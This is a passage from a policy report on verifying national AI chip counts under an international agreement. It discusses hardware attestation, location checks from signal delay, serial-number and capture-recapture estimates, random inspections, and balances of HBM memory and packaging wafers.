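More frequent reports also produce more false failures. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) warns that one bad signal can wrongly condemn hardware worth millions, and that large AI supercomputers have almost no slack. If one report in a thousand failed by mistake, weekly reports from 1,370,000 chips would produce 1,370 false failures a week. Reports every 90 days, the same interval as register updates in the draft agreement, would be enough for the count and cause much less trouble.

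The verifier would also have to run its own checking service. Even Intel's independent attestation service for Nvidia's H100 and B200 passes the evidence to Nvidia's service and issues no result if that service is unavailable (Intel, 2026). If the declaring state's chipmaker ran the equivalent service, it could stop the count by taking the service offline. The verifier should therefore keep its own copies of the root certificates, reference values and revocation lists.

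The verifier doesn't need to know where the chips are to count them. The state could send all reports through a national gateway, which would hide the data centres' network addresses and make it harder to work out who owns them. The gateway could block or delay a signed report but couldn't forge one. The state would then reveal a chip's location only when the verifier picked that chip for a spot check.

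If the agreement also restricts where chips may go, the verifier can estimate their location from the delay of a reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second and have to go there and back. If *t* is the delay, the chip can be no further away than

*t* × 200,000 km/s ÷ 2

Alpay and Alpay received a reply from a B200 at one measuring point after 0.79 milliseconds, so the chip had to be within 79 kilometres of that point. By combining measurements from 168 points, they placed it within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. An operator can make a chip look further away by adding delay but can't make it look closer. Replies sent through a distant national gateway arrive too late to be of much use in locating a chip, so the state can't hide its sites this way and also prove where they are.

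Some sites, especially military ones, have no outside connection. The verifier could publish a challenge, and the operator could carry it in on a disk and bring the signed replies out. This would show that the replies were signed after the challenge was published, but without reliable timing, an ordinary computer could have produced them in place of the chips. On-site audits would be better evidence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, presents them as the option for such sites under the proposed US law. A state that refuses inspectors in its fabs may be just as unwilling to let them into a military data centre. In that case, the verifier should count those chips separately and not treat their reports as equal to the rest.

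### The incentive to report

The Trusted Computing Group notes that attestation has no effect on security if the verifier only logs the results and nobody acts on them. Under voluntary reporting, the government wants its declared chips to report, because the verifier will ask about the missing ones. The company that runs the chips may not care, since it has to maintain the software and open a connection but gains nothing from doing so.

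A licence that expires would give the company a reason to have its chips report. Each licence would let a chip run for a limited time, or for a limited amount of computing, and the chip would get a new one when it reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one design in which each computation uses up part of an allowance, enforced by small security blocks spread across the chip. With 10,000 blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, they would take up at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. But designs of this kind still lack working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop them, and another four years to deploy them widely.

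With licences, a company has to keep reporting its declared chips or they soon stop working. But the state could build secret chips without the feature, or sign their licences itself. To prevent that signing, the verifier would have to sign every licence too. A rival could then shut down the state's data centres by refusing to sign, and it is hard to imagine a major power accepting that.

A weaker version may be easier to accept. The verifier could send a signed receipt for each report, and the state's own regulator would renew the licence on seeing it. In an emergency, the regulator could renew licences without receipts. The verifier would notice that the reports had stopped but couldn't turn anything off. This would encourage ordinary companies to report, but it wouldn't restrain a government that had decided to cheat.

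### American rules and Chinese objections

No law yet requires such a count. The closest proposal is the US Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smuggling. In the interview *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Rehman quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the government a year to require that exported chips have a mechanism for checking whether they have been diverted. The options include periodic audits and location checks based on signal delay. In November the bill was being considered for inclusion in the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December.

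The act would not create an expiring licence. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars interpreting the act as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. The act would also apply only to chips that go abroad or move within a foreign country, so it wouldn't produce a count of American production.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia is a member, but its representatives privately told the bill's cosponsor Bill Foster that the company could implement them, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In December 2025, it had announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are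 in.

Independent researchers mostly think that delay-based checks can work. Jacob Feldgoise of the Georgetown research centre CSET told Tavenner that, of the five categories of methods he and his colleagues examined, only physical inspections and delay-based checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also finds a software-only version feasible and relatively cheap, and suggests combining it with a central chip registry. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* adds that such checks could later help monitor international agreements, but that they reveal little about chips in transit or in warehouses.

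Chinese regulators have objected to tracking features in American chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The objection is understandable because a feature that a foreign company controls could do more than report a location. It would be weaker for chips that Chinese firms design themselves, with their own firmware and keys, but a foreign verifier has the least reason to trust those keys. Joint certification could help, because China would control the chip and the verifier would control only its own certificate.

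### If the cryptography fails

Anthropic and OpenAI each reported finding weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, December 5, 2026). They named no algorithms but said the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which should withstand quantum computers. Nvidia (2025) lists P-384, an elliptic-curve method older than those standards, for its network devices. No public information shows whether the weaknesses affect P-384.

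The count would be unreliable if somebody could work out private keys from public ones. A cheat could forge certificates for any number of invented chips. A state caught with an unlisted chip could also claim that its rival had forged the report, and the verifier might be unable to prove otherwise.

Nobody can replace a weak key once it is burned into a chip's fuses, whereas website operators can replace theirs with a software update. Some chips may be able to derive new keys from another secret in the hardware, if their designers planned for it. Huawei's white paper lists post-quantum security among its future aims. Parties now designing chips for an agreement should include post-quantum signatures. For older chips with a broken signature method, the verifier would have to rely on inspections and physical fingerprints, which don't depend on a secret key.

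## Estimating how many chips have not reported

Of the 1,000,000 chips declared in the running example, 100,000 have not reported. The verifier has to judge how many of these failed to report for ordinary reasons, and public data on Nvidia's chips give a rough idea of how many to expect. The verifier also wants to know how many chips the state never declared, which it can estimate with methods that wartime analysts and biologists have used for populations they could only partly see.

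### Ordinary reasons for silence

Many of the chips that have not reported are probably still in warehouses. At the end of 2025, Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025). About 100,000 of them were GH200s, which combine the GPU with an ordinary processor. The unsold stock equalled more than a sixth of the 4 million chips of the same generation that Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia finished 45% of the unsold chips in the third quarter of that year. Nvidia expected the first batch to reach China by mid-February 2026, but Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) did not report a shipment until late August. If those chips came from the 2025 stock, some had been in storage for about a year. By November, Nvidia had stopped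 shipping again, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

A change in the law can suddenly create such a stock. When the US restricted exports of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI divided this by the estimated cost of making an H20 and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which agrees with independent reports. Nvidia had been selling about 350,000 H20s a quarter, so the unsold chips equaled nearly two quarters of sales.

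Stock is the easiest explanation to check, because the state can show the verifier the stored chips. Company accounts are a poor substitute for inspection, because total inventory can rise while the stock of finished goods falls. Nvidia's inventory grew from $21.4 billion in January 2026 to $31.6 billion about six months later, but Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite*, points out that 78% of the later figure was unfinished goods and raw materials. Finished goods fell from $8.8 billion to about $7 billion over the same period.

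After a sale, a chip still has to reach a data centre and get power. Chipmakers often deliver to a server assembler first, and installation can then take weeks or months, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported a three-month gap in early 2025 between buying GPUs and earning money from them. Epoch AI assumes the gap had shrunk to about five weeks by the end of that year. It estimates that CoreWeave then owned about 520,000 GPUs and was operating 497,000, leaving 23,000, or 4%, waiting for power. (Epoch AI also gives the number waiting as 79,000, which doesn't fit these totals and may be in H100-equivalents.) *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts worldwide sales at 20 million H100-equivalents and operating capacity at 16 million. The difference follows from an assumed delay of one quarter, so it isn't separate evidence of how long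 installation takes.

If production is steady, the number of silent chips is the production rate multiplied by the average delay between the final test and the first report. At 1,000,000 chips a year, a five-week delay leaves about 96,000 chips silent at any moment, and a three-month delay leaves 250,000. The 100,000 silent chips in the example are about five weeks' output, which is plausible. The verifier should keep the year's tally open for a few months after December so that late chips can still report. If nearly every chip had reported by December 31, the verifier would have reason to suspect invented keys.

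Failed chips account for fewer of the missing reports than one might expect. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and their high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. If each interruption had destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would fail in a year. The true rate must be lower, because a restart or repair fixes many of these faults. A failed chip is missing from the tally only if it failed between its final test and its first report. If 1% of chips failed in that period, they would account for 10,000 of the chips that have not reported.

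Retirement should explain almost none of this year's non-reporting chips, since Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years. It matters for older chips that left service before the accounting began. Owners also don't retire chips on a fixed schedule. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 2022 fleet during 2023 but will retire none in 2026, because demand for older chips is still strong.

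Isolation is the hardest of these reasons to check, because the state may treat the number of chips at a military data centre as a secret. It could then claim that any number of silent chips are at such sites. The parties should probably agree in advance on the maximum number it can claim this way, and the state would have to show the verifier any silent chips beyond that number.

Chips can also be missing because they were illegally diverted. A gap between the number ordered and the number installed doesn't show whether the rest were diverted or are in a warehouse. Epoch AI mentions an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia, and that the rest may have gone to China.

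### Serial numbers

*An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how Allied analysts used the serial numbers on captured equipment to estimate how many tanks Germany was making.

Suppose a factory numbers its products 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to an unknown total *N*. An analyst sees *k* of them, picked at random, and the highest number is *m*. The total must be at least *m*, but it is probably somewhat larger. Below *m* there are *m* − *k* numbers that the analyst hasn't seen. They lie in *k* gaps, one before the lowest number seen and one between each number and the next. The average gap therefore contains (*m* − *k*)/*k* unseen numbers, which is the same as *m*/*k* − 1. The gap above *m* should on average be as large as the others, so the analyst adds one more:

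*N* ≈ *m* + *m*/*k* − 1

If the analyst sees five chips, numbered 112, 340, 555, 731 and 900, the estimate is 900 + 900/5 − 1 = 1,079. The typical error is about 17% with five chips and 1% with 100.

Ruggles and Brodie compared the wartime estimates of monthly tank production with German records found after the war:

| Month | Estimate from serial numbers | Conventional intelligence estimate | German records |
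|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The first estimate was almost 40% too high, but the other two were within about 10% of the true figures. Conventional intelligence estimates were four to eight times the true figures.

The method is useful to a verifier because nobody has to see the hidden items. A tank that never left Germany still used up a serial number, which raised the numbers on later tanks that did leave. If a state numbered all its AI chips in one sequence, the secret chips would leave gaps in the serial numbers of the chips that report.

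Electronic chip IDs give the verifier lot, wafer and position numbers. Once enough chips have reported, the verifier can work out how many positions a wafer has and how many wafers a lot has, and apply the tank formula to the lot numbers. In the running example, a wafer has room for 60 dies, of which 36 work, and a lot has 25 wafers. The 100,000 secret chips need 200,000 working dies, or about 222 lots. If the fab set aside complete lots for them, about 222 lot numbers would never appear. If it took one wafer from each of many lots, the verifier would see lots with reports from chips on only 24 of the 25 wafers.

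The missing lots may have become phone chips, so gaps of this kind are not proof of hidden AI chips. The fab could also hide dies better by taking three or four good ones from every wafer and recording them as failures. The verifier might still notice, because real defects tend to cluster, often near the edge of the wafer, while dies removed at random would be scattered. But this is much weaker evidence than a missing lot.

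If the fab gives each chip a random 64-bit number, the highest number seen depends on how many chips the verifier has looked at, not on how many exist. The public keys that chips use for attestation are already random in this way. So if a state publishes only a cryptographic commitment to its list and lets chips report without revealing their chip IDs, the verifier has nothing to apply the formula to. The state has a legitimate reason to hide the positions, because they reveal the yield as well as any secret chips.

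Unlike the Germans, a state that signs a chip agreement will know that its serial numbers are being analysed. Even if the agreement required consecutive numbers, the fab could number its secret chips in a second sequence, leaving no gaps in the first. The method looks most useful for chips made before negotiations began, when the fab had no reason to disguise its numbers, so it would help the verifier check the opening stock.

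### Two overlapping lists

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then later catch more and see what share has marks. For chips, being on the attested list takes the place of being marked, and the second catch is a set of chips whose identities inspectors read in person.

Suppose that in another year 870,000 identities have reported. Inspectors read 2,000 chips, chosen at random from all the places where this year's chips might be, and find that 1,740 are on the attested list. That is 87%. If the 2,000 are typical, the list covers 87% of all the chips, so the total is 870,000 ÷ 0.87 = 1,000,000. With *A* for the attested count, *n* for the chips that inspectors read and *r* for those on both lists:

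*N* ≈ *A* × *n* / *r*

Allowing only for chance, the 95% range is about 983,000 to 1,017,000 chips, which is quite precise for a check of only 2,000. If the state had declared 950,000, it would have to explain where the other 50,000 came from.

The formula assumes that a chip's chance of being in the inspectors' sample doesn't depend on whether it reports, and this is hard to achieve. In a running data centre nearly every chip reports, and in a warehouse few do. If inspectors choose chips in convenient places, the answer can be badly wrong, as these invented results show:

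| Where inspectors read the 2,000 chips | On the attested list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| At random among all accessible chips | 1,740 | 1,000,000 |
| Mostly in running data centres | 1,960 | 888,000 |
| Mostly in warehouses and repair shops | 1,200 | 1,450,000 |

Careless matching also causes errors. If inspectors misread the identities of 20 chips that are on the list, the overlap falls to 1,720 and the estimate rises by nearly 12,000.

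Invented keys are worse, because they can make a false declaration look true. Suppose the state again covers 100,000 secret chips with 100,000 invented keys and declares 1,100,000. The attested count rises to 970,000. Inspectors still find 1,740 of their 2,000 chips on the list, because they sample physical chips and the invented keys don't belong to any. The estimate is now about 1,115,000, close enough to the false declaration to seem to confirm it. The verifier should use the attested count in this formula only after spot checks have shown that the reporting identities belong to real chips.

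### Random inspection

A verifier that only wants to know whether there are any undeclared chips can use a simpler test. It picks chips at random from the racks in the places it can enter, not from the state's list, and checks whether each is on that list. If 1% of the chips in those places are undeclared, a random sample of 300 will include at least one undeclared chip with a probability of 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%.

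Baker describes how such inspections could work, using nuclear inspections as a model. Inspectors would count the chips in server rooms, read the identities of some of them, and look for chips in rooms that supposedly contain none. Others would watch the exits so nobody could move chips from one room to the next ahead of the inspection. He also suggests that sites keep each chip for a minimum time after it arrives. Otherwise an operator could claim that the chip an inspector wants to see has just left.

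If the verifier draws 300 chips and finds none undeclared, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the accessible chips are undeclared. If a million chips are accessible, almost 10,000 could still be undeclared, about as many as in the smallest data centre that Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find reliably. If the verifier draws 3,000 chips and again finds none undeclared, the limit falls to about 1,000. If three of the 300 chips are undeclared, the best estimate is 10,000 in total, with a 95% range of about 2,000 to 29,000. The exact number is then less urgent, because even one undeclared chip shows that the list is incomplete.

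These figures hold only if the draws are spread over all the chips. Undeclared chips are likely to be together, because whoever hides them wants to use them as a cluster. Suppose a million chips are in 100 halls of 10,000 each and one hall is entirely undeclared. If inspectors visit ten halls and check 30 chips in each, they still make 300 checks, but their chance of finding an undeclared chip is 10% instead of 95%. They would do much better to visit more halls and check fewer chips in each.

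### How incomplete real lists are

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes a public attempt to build such a list from outside, by assigning the world's leading AI chips to large American cloud companies, the AI developer xAI and Chinese customers as a group. In the version that Koopmanschap and Barten use, 15.7 million chips, or 78% of the total, have a named corporate owner. Another 1.12 million belong to customers in China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them known smaller companies. Locations are much harder to find, and the facilities that Epoch AI had identified contained only 15% of the chips.

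Epoch AI also publishes shares of computing power, which aren't comparable with these counts because newer chips are faster. According to its *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Most of the chips without a named owner are probably not hidden. Epoch AI thinks that dozens of smaller cloud companies may own the majority of the unassigned Nvidia chips, and Tesla has disclosed that it owns 120,000 H100-equivalents. But the number of unassigned chips is uncertain. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had forgotten to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from this number, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Later that month, it added an estimate that Nvidia chips equivalent to roughly 300,000 to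 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

Estimates of how many chips companies made have also needed large corrections. In March, after Amazon disclosed new figures, Epoch AI (2026) cut its estimate for the company's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Its estimate for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 2.54 million by October 2025, was about 15% below the 3 million announced by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time. Epoch AI discusses possible reasons for the gap but doesn't settle on one. Although these are careful estimates of openly sold products, several of the errors are as large as the biggest hidden cluster that Koopmanschap and Barten consider possible, around a million chips, so a verifier couldn't find 100,000 secret chips by subtracting one such estimate from another.

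The overlap method can badly undercount chips when both lists favour the same ones. In the same data, the located facilities contain about 3 million chips. Epoch AI looked for large facilities, which mostly belong to large companies, so suppose that all 3 million belong to named owners. The overlap is then complete, and the formula gives a world total of 15.7 million × 3 million ÷ 3 million = 15.7 million chips, 4.5 million fewer than the sales estimates. A verifier would also undercount if both its attestations and its inspections came mainly from the big cloud companies.

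### Chips that nobody can sample

A concealed site is the extreme case, because its chips never report and inspectors never read them. Suppose a state has 1,000,000 accessible chips, of which 870,000 report, and another 100,000 at a concealed site. Inspectors read 2,000 accessible chips, find about 1,740 on the list and estimate a total of 1,000,000. They would get the same estimate if the concealed site held 1,000,000 chips. Random inspection would also miss the hidden chips, because it samples only places that inspectors can enter. Serial numbers could reveal the hidden chips without anyone seeing them, but only if the fab had numbered them in the same sequence as the others. All three estimates therefore cover only the chips that the verifier can reach and any that share a number sequence with them, however large the sample.

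Some secret chips may end up where inspectors can find them, because chips break and somebody may send them to an ordinary repair shop or sell them second-hand. If 1% of 100,000 secret chips passed through repair shops in a year and inspectors read one in twenty of the chips there, they would expect to find 50 secret chips. But a careful state would repair its secret chips on site or destroy them, so finding none is only weak evidence that none exist.

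The record of nuclear inspections is discouraging. Baker recounts that an early safeguards system, built around declared nuclear facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. He counts four states in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War. The IAEA's routine checks of declared material did not lead it to the hidden site in any of the four states.

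## Counting memory stacks and advanced packages

Chips at a secret site don't send attestations, and inspectors can't sample them. But making those chips still required memory and packaging. If a verifier knows how much of each the state used, it can estimate how many chips the state could have made, wherever those chips are now.

### Why these two inputs

Few companies make HBM or advanced packages, and most of what they make goes into AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four leading US AI chip designers took about 90% of the world's HBM by value and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, but only about 10% of its advanced logic wafers. Other companies' AI chips used some of the remaining HBM, so AI's total share of HBM was higher.

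Suppose AI chips take 90% of a state's HBM and 10% of its advanced wafers, and the state secretly makes 10% more of them. Its HBM use rises by 9%, but its wafer use rises by only 1%. Outsiders are unlikely to notice a 1% rise, because their estimates of wafer output differ by more than that. Even for TSMC, which publishes its revenue for each generation of wafers, Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of 3-nanometre output in 2025 are 4 to 13% above those of the research firm SemiAnalysis.

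Accounting for memory has already revealed one large purchase by companies other than the four designers. Epoch AI estimates quarterly global HBM supply by dividing one maker's HBM revenue by its market share, then subtracts its estimate of the memory that the four designers' chips needed. In the last quarter of 2024, this left 36% of the supply unexplained, or about $2.65 billion out of $7.5 billion. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped around 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies that December, just before US export controls took effect. Epoch AI values that shipment at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, which would explain between half and two-thirds of the gap. A quarter later, the unexplained share had fallen to 15%.

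Analysts could tell from the subtraction that a lot of memory had gone somewhere else, but they needed reports about the buyers to learn who had it. Epoch AI also warns that its remainder includes stock held by other firms and errors in its own model, so a small remainder would have been weak evidence that memory had gone elsewhere.

### The memory balance

A verifier can set out a state's memory like a household account. It adds up the HBM stacks that the state had or obtained, takes away those that didn't go into AI chips, and converts the rest into chips:

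chips = (opening stock + production + imports − closing stock − other uses) × packaging yield ÷ stacks per chip

If the parties agree to declare every package that contains HBM, "other uses" should be small. It would cover test samples and loose stacks sold abroad.

Take another invented state, which declares 1,000,000 chips. The verifier has put together these figures:

| | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
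| Opening stock | 1,200,000 |
| Domestic production | 4,000,000 |
| Imports | 4,400,000 |
| Closing stock | −400,000 |
| Other uses | −200,000 |
| Available for AI chips | 9,000,000 |

With a packaging yield of 95% and eight stacks per chip, the result is 9,000,000 × 0.95 ÷ 8 = 1,068,750 chips. That is 68,750 more than the state declared, so it has about 580,000 stacks to explain. But the result depends heavily on some of the terms:

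| Change to the example | Estimated chips | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,068,750 | – |
| 500,000 more stacks in the opening stock | 1,128,125 | +59,375 |
| Domestic production 20% higher | 1,163,750 | +95,000 |
| No other uses | 1,092,500 | +23,750 |
| Packaging yield of 90% | 1,012,500 | −56,250 |
| Packaging yield of 99% | 1,113,750 | +45,000 |
| Six stacks per chip | 1,425,000 | +356,250 |
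| A tenth of the stacks go into chips with four each | 1,175,625 | +106,875 |

The number of stacks per chip matters most, and it is the easiest term to check for any chip the verifier can obtain, because an X-ray is enough. But the secret chips may carry fewer stacks than the declared ones. The same supply of memory would then be enough for more chips, each with less memory, so the balance limits the total memory in a state's AI chips more reliably than it limits the number of chips.

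Packaging yield is harder to learn. Epoch AI assumes 95 to 99% for the mature version of CoWoS. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) assumes only 70% when it estimates how many AI chips China's own memory production could support in 2026. Its guess of 7 million units of memory gives 7,000,000 × 0.7 ÷ 8 = 612,500 chips, which it rounds to 600,000. The article calls these units "dies", but the calculation works only if they are stacks. A verifier who mistook a count of dies for a count of stacks could overestimate the number of chips eightfold.

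The same article estimates that Chinese stockpiles were enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which is 13 million stacks divided by eight stacks per chip. Applying the 70% yield that the article uses for domestic memory would lower the estimate to about 1.1 million.

A state can exploit this uncertainty. If the invented state claimed a yield of 70% but achieved 95%, it could hide about 281,000 chips. The verifier's best protection is to ask for the failed packages, as it would for any other claimed scrap. At a yield of 95%, the failed packages would contain 450,000 stacks, and a plant that recovered half of them could make almost 27,000 more chips.

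Stockpiles can exceed a year's use. According to AI Frontiers, Huawei and Baidu had already bought 6 million stacks from Samsung before the 7 million of December 2024. The combined 13 million is more than the invented state uses in a year. A verifier that started counting in January 2025 and left out these stacks would have underestimated the supply in every later year in which Chinese firms drew on them.

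Published accounts give only a rough idea of a company's stock. In January 2026, Nvidia had raw materials worth $3.8 billion. Epoch AI assumes that 70 to 80% of Nvidia's inventory was for data-centre GPUs and that HBM made up 30 to 70% of the raw materials for them. Nvidia could therefore have had between $0.8 billion and $2.1 billion of unused HBM. Most Chinese chip designers report far less about their business than Nvidia does.

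### The package balance

Packaging plants process many interposers together on one round wafer before cutting them apart. A count of these wafers gives a second estimate:

chips = packaging wafers used × interposers per wafer × packaging yield

Epoch AI works out the number of interposers per wafer from the parts each interposer must carry. Suppose a chip has two logic dies of 600 square millimetres each and eight memory stacks of 11 by 11 millimetres. Together they cover 2,168 square millimetres and, with some space between them, fit on an interposer 50 millimetres square. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across, or 294 if the outer 3 millimetres are unusable. Only 21 whole interposers fit on the wafer, fewer than the 27 given by dividing the areas, because squares leave unused space around the edge of a circle.

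If the invented state used 54,000 of these wafers, it could have made 54,000 × 21 × 0.95 = 1,077,300 chips, which is within 1% of the estimate based on memory stacks. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculations assume the same 95% packaging yield. If the true yield were 99%, both estimates would be about 4% too low and would still agree.

A better test leaves out the yield. The 54,000 wafers hold 1,134,000 interposers. Dividing 9,000,000 stacks by that number gives 7.9 stacks per interposer, close to the eight that the state declared. Failed packages don't change this ratio, because each one uses up an interposer as well as its memory. If the ratio were nearer six, the verifier would know that it had missed some memory or that the plant had packaged something other than the declared chip.

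Interposer size matters as much here as the number of stacks does in the memory balance. A chip with one logic die and four stacks needs about half the area, so a wafer would hold at least 42. The verifier therefore needs the measurements of every type of chip the plant packages.

A plant's installed capacity sets a much looser limit on chip output than the number of wafers it used. If the state's plants could process 6,000 wafers a month, they could process 72,000 a year, enough for about 1,436,000 chips. A declaration of 1,000,000 chips would pass this check even if the state had made 400,000 more. A new plant may have idle machines because it lacks memory, orders or trained staff, and outsiders can't see any of these reasons.

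Estimates for TSMC show how large the gap can be. Epoch AI estimates that the four US designers used 99% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025, but only 83 to 86% in each of the next three quarters, after TSMC expanded that capacity. Other customers probably used some of the remaining capacity, and some of it may have been idle.

The capacity is also uncertain. Analysts put it at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. If it grew steadily, the total for 2025 was between 600,000 and 690,000 wafers. At 21 chips per wafer and a yield of 95%, the difference between those totals is about 1.8 million chips, so someone checking a declared total against capacity figures like these would detect only a very large lie.

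### Where the figures could come from

A verifier outside the plants would have to combine several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' shipment records | How much they sold, when and to whom | The customer may pass the goods on |
| Customs data | Goods that crossed a border | Broad categories, false descriptions and smuggling |
| Company accounts | Sales in money | Prices and stack sizes vary |
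| Teardowns | Stacks per chip, interposer size, memory maker | Nothing about totals |
| Substrate purchases | A limit on packages made | Other large chips need substrates too |
| Bonding-tool purchases | A limit on capacity | Machines may stand idle |

Shipment records are the best of these because they count actual stacks. They also cover most of the market, since Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron account for 97% of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers. The three companies are in South Korea and the US, so a verifier would need those two governments to provide the records. If the US were the verifier, it could probably get them. The declaring state might then object that its rival had supplied the evidence against it, and third countries would find Korean records more convincing.

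But a supplier knows only its own customer. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors. US rules restricted loose HBM but not HBM already built into a chip, so the packages appeared legal, and buyers could remove the memory once it reached China. Samsung's records would have shown sales to Taiwan, and customs records would have shown imports of processors. According to AI Frontiers, SemiAnalysis believed the practice had stopped, because the companies' revenues had returned to normal. In November 2026, however, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information of memory reaching China through decoy processors and Hong Kong.

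Customs data would be weak evidence even without smuggling, because the international customs code for memory chips covers ordinary memory as well as HBM unless a country subdivides it. The exporting country's data are still useful because the declaring state can't change them.

Money spent on HBM is a poor measure of how many stacks were bought. Suppose a memory maker reports HBM sales of $1.4 billion to one country. At $12 to $15 per gigabyte, the range that Epoch AI uses for an older generation, this buys 5.8 to 7.3 million stacks of 16 gigabytes, or 3.9 to 4.9 million stacks of 24 gigabytes. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, reports that people familiar with the trade told Reuters that black-market HBM can cost Chinese firms several times the normal price.

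In a teardown, a laboratory buys a chip and takes it apart. This gives the verifier several of the facts it needs, including the number of stacks, the size of the interposer and often the maker of the memory. A teardown gives no totals, but it can show that a total was calculated from the wrong design.

Each package needs a substrate, so if a foreign company supplies the substrates, its sales set an upper limit on the number of packages that doesn't depend on the state's declaration. The limit is loose, because large server processors also use substrates and some substrates fail. Interposer wafers are harder to track. Their wiring is coarse compared with that of a logic die, so an older domestic fab can make them without any foreign supplier noticing.

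### Serial numbers in the memory

If each stack has its own number, the verifier can follow individual stacks instead of only comparing totals. JEDEC, which sets standards for memory chips, has required such a number for years. Its *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2015) specifies a read-only 82-bit register in every stack. The register contains a 34-bit serial number, enough for about 17 billion stacks, and codes for the maker and the place, year and week of manufacture. The logic die can read the register through a test port at any time, even during normal operation.

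Newer generations seem to have kept the feature. *Testing and Training HBM (High Bandwidth Memory) DRAM Using IEEE 1500* (Patel, 2024), a post on the blog of the chip-design software company Cadence, says that the port has been part of HBM from the first generation to HBM3 and can return a unique device ID. HBM3E is a faster version of HBM3, so it very probably has a device ID too.

Chipmakers could add the serial number of each memory stack to a chip's attestation report. The registers that hold these numbers total only 82 bytes for eight stacks. The verifier could compare the reported numbers with those of the stacks that foreign memory makers have sold to the declaring state.

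In the running example, the state had 8.8 million stacks, and 900,000 chips have reported. If all the memory was foreign, the reports account for 7.2 million stacks by serial number. The state says that 800,000 of the others are in the 100,000 declared chips that haven't reported, 400,000 are in failed packages and 400,000 are in storage. The verifier can now pick serial numbers at random from the last two groups and ask to see those stacks. If one in eight of these 800,000 stacks were in secret chips, 18 requests would give a 90% chance of picking at least one. Without serial numbers, the state could show the inspectors any stacks it had, including new ones that it hadn't declared.

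Inspectors can also use the register to find the age of the memory. The same state declared that it started the year with 1,000,000 stacks and built 8,000,000 into finished chips, so at most 12.5% of the stacks in this year's chips can be older than the year. If inspectors read a random sample of chips and found that 30% of their stacks were older, about 2.4 million would have come from earlier stock. The state would have to explain where it had kept the 1.4 million beyond its declared opening stock. This is one of the few ways to check an opening stock after the state has used it up.

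None of this is secure against a state that writes its own firmware. A stack's serial number is unsigned, so it doesn't prove which stack it came from. The logic die reads the numbers and signs the report, and its firmware could send any numbers it was given. If the state had invented 100,000 identities to cover 100,000 secret chips, it could assign the secret chips' 800,000 stack numbers to those identities. Every stack that the foreign makers had sold would then appear to be in a declared chip. Inspectors would still have to X-ray some chips to confirm that they contain as many stacks as they report.

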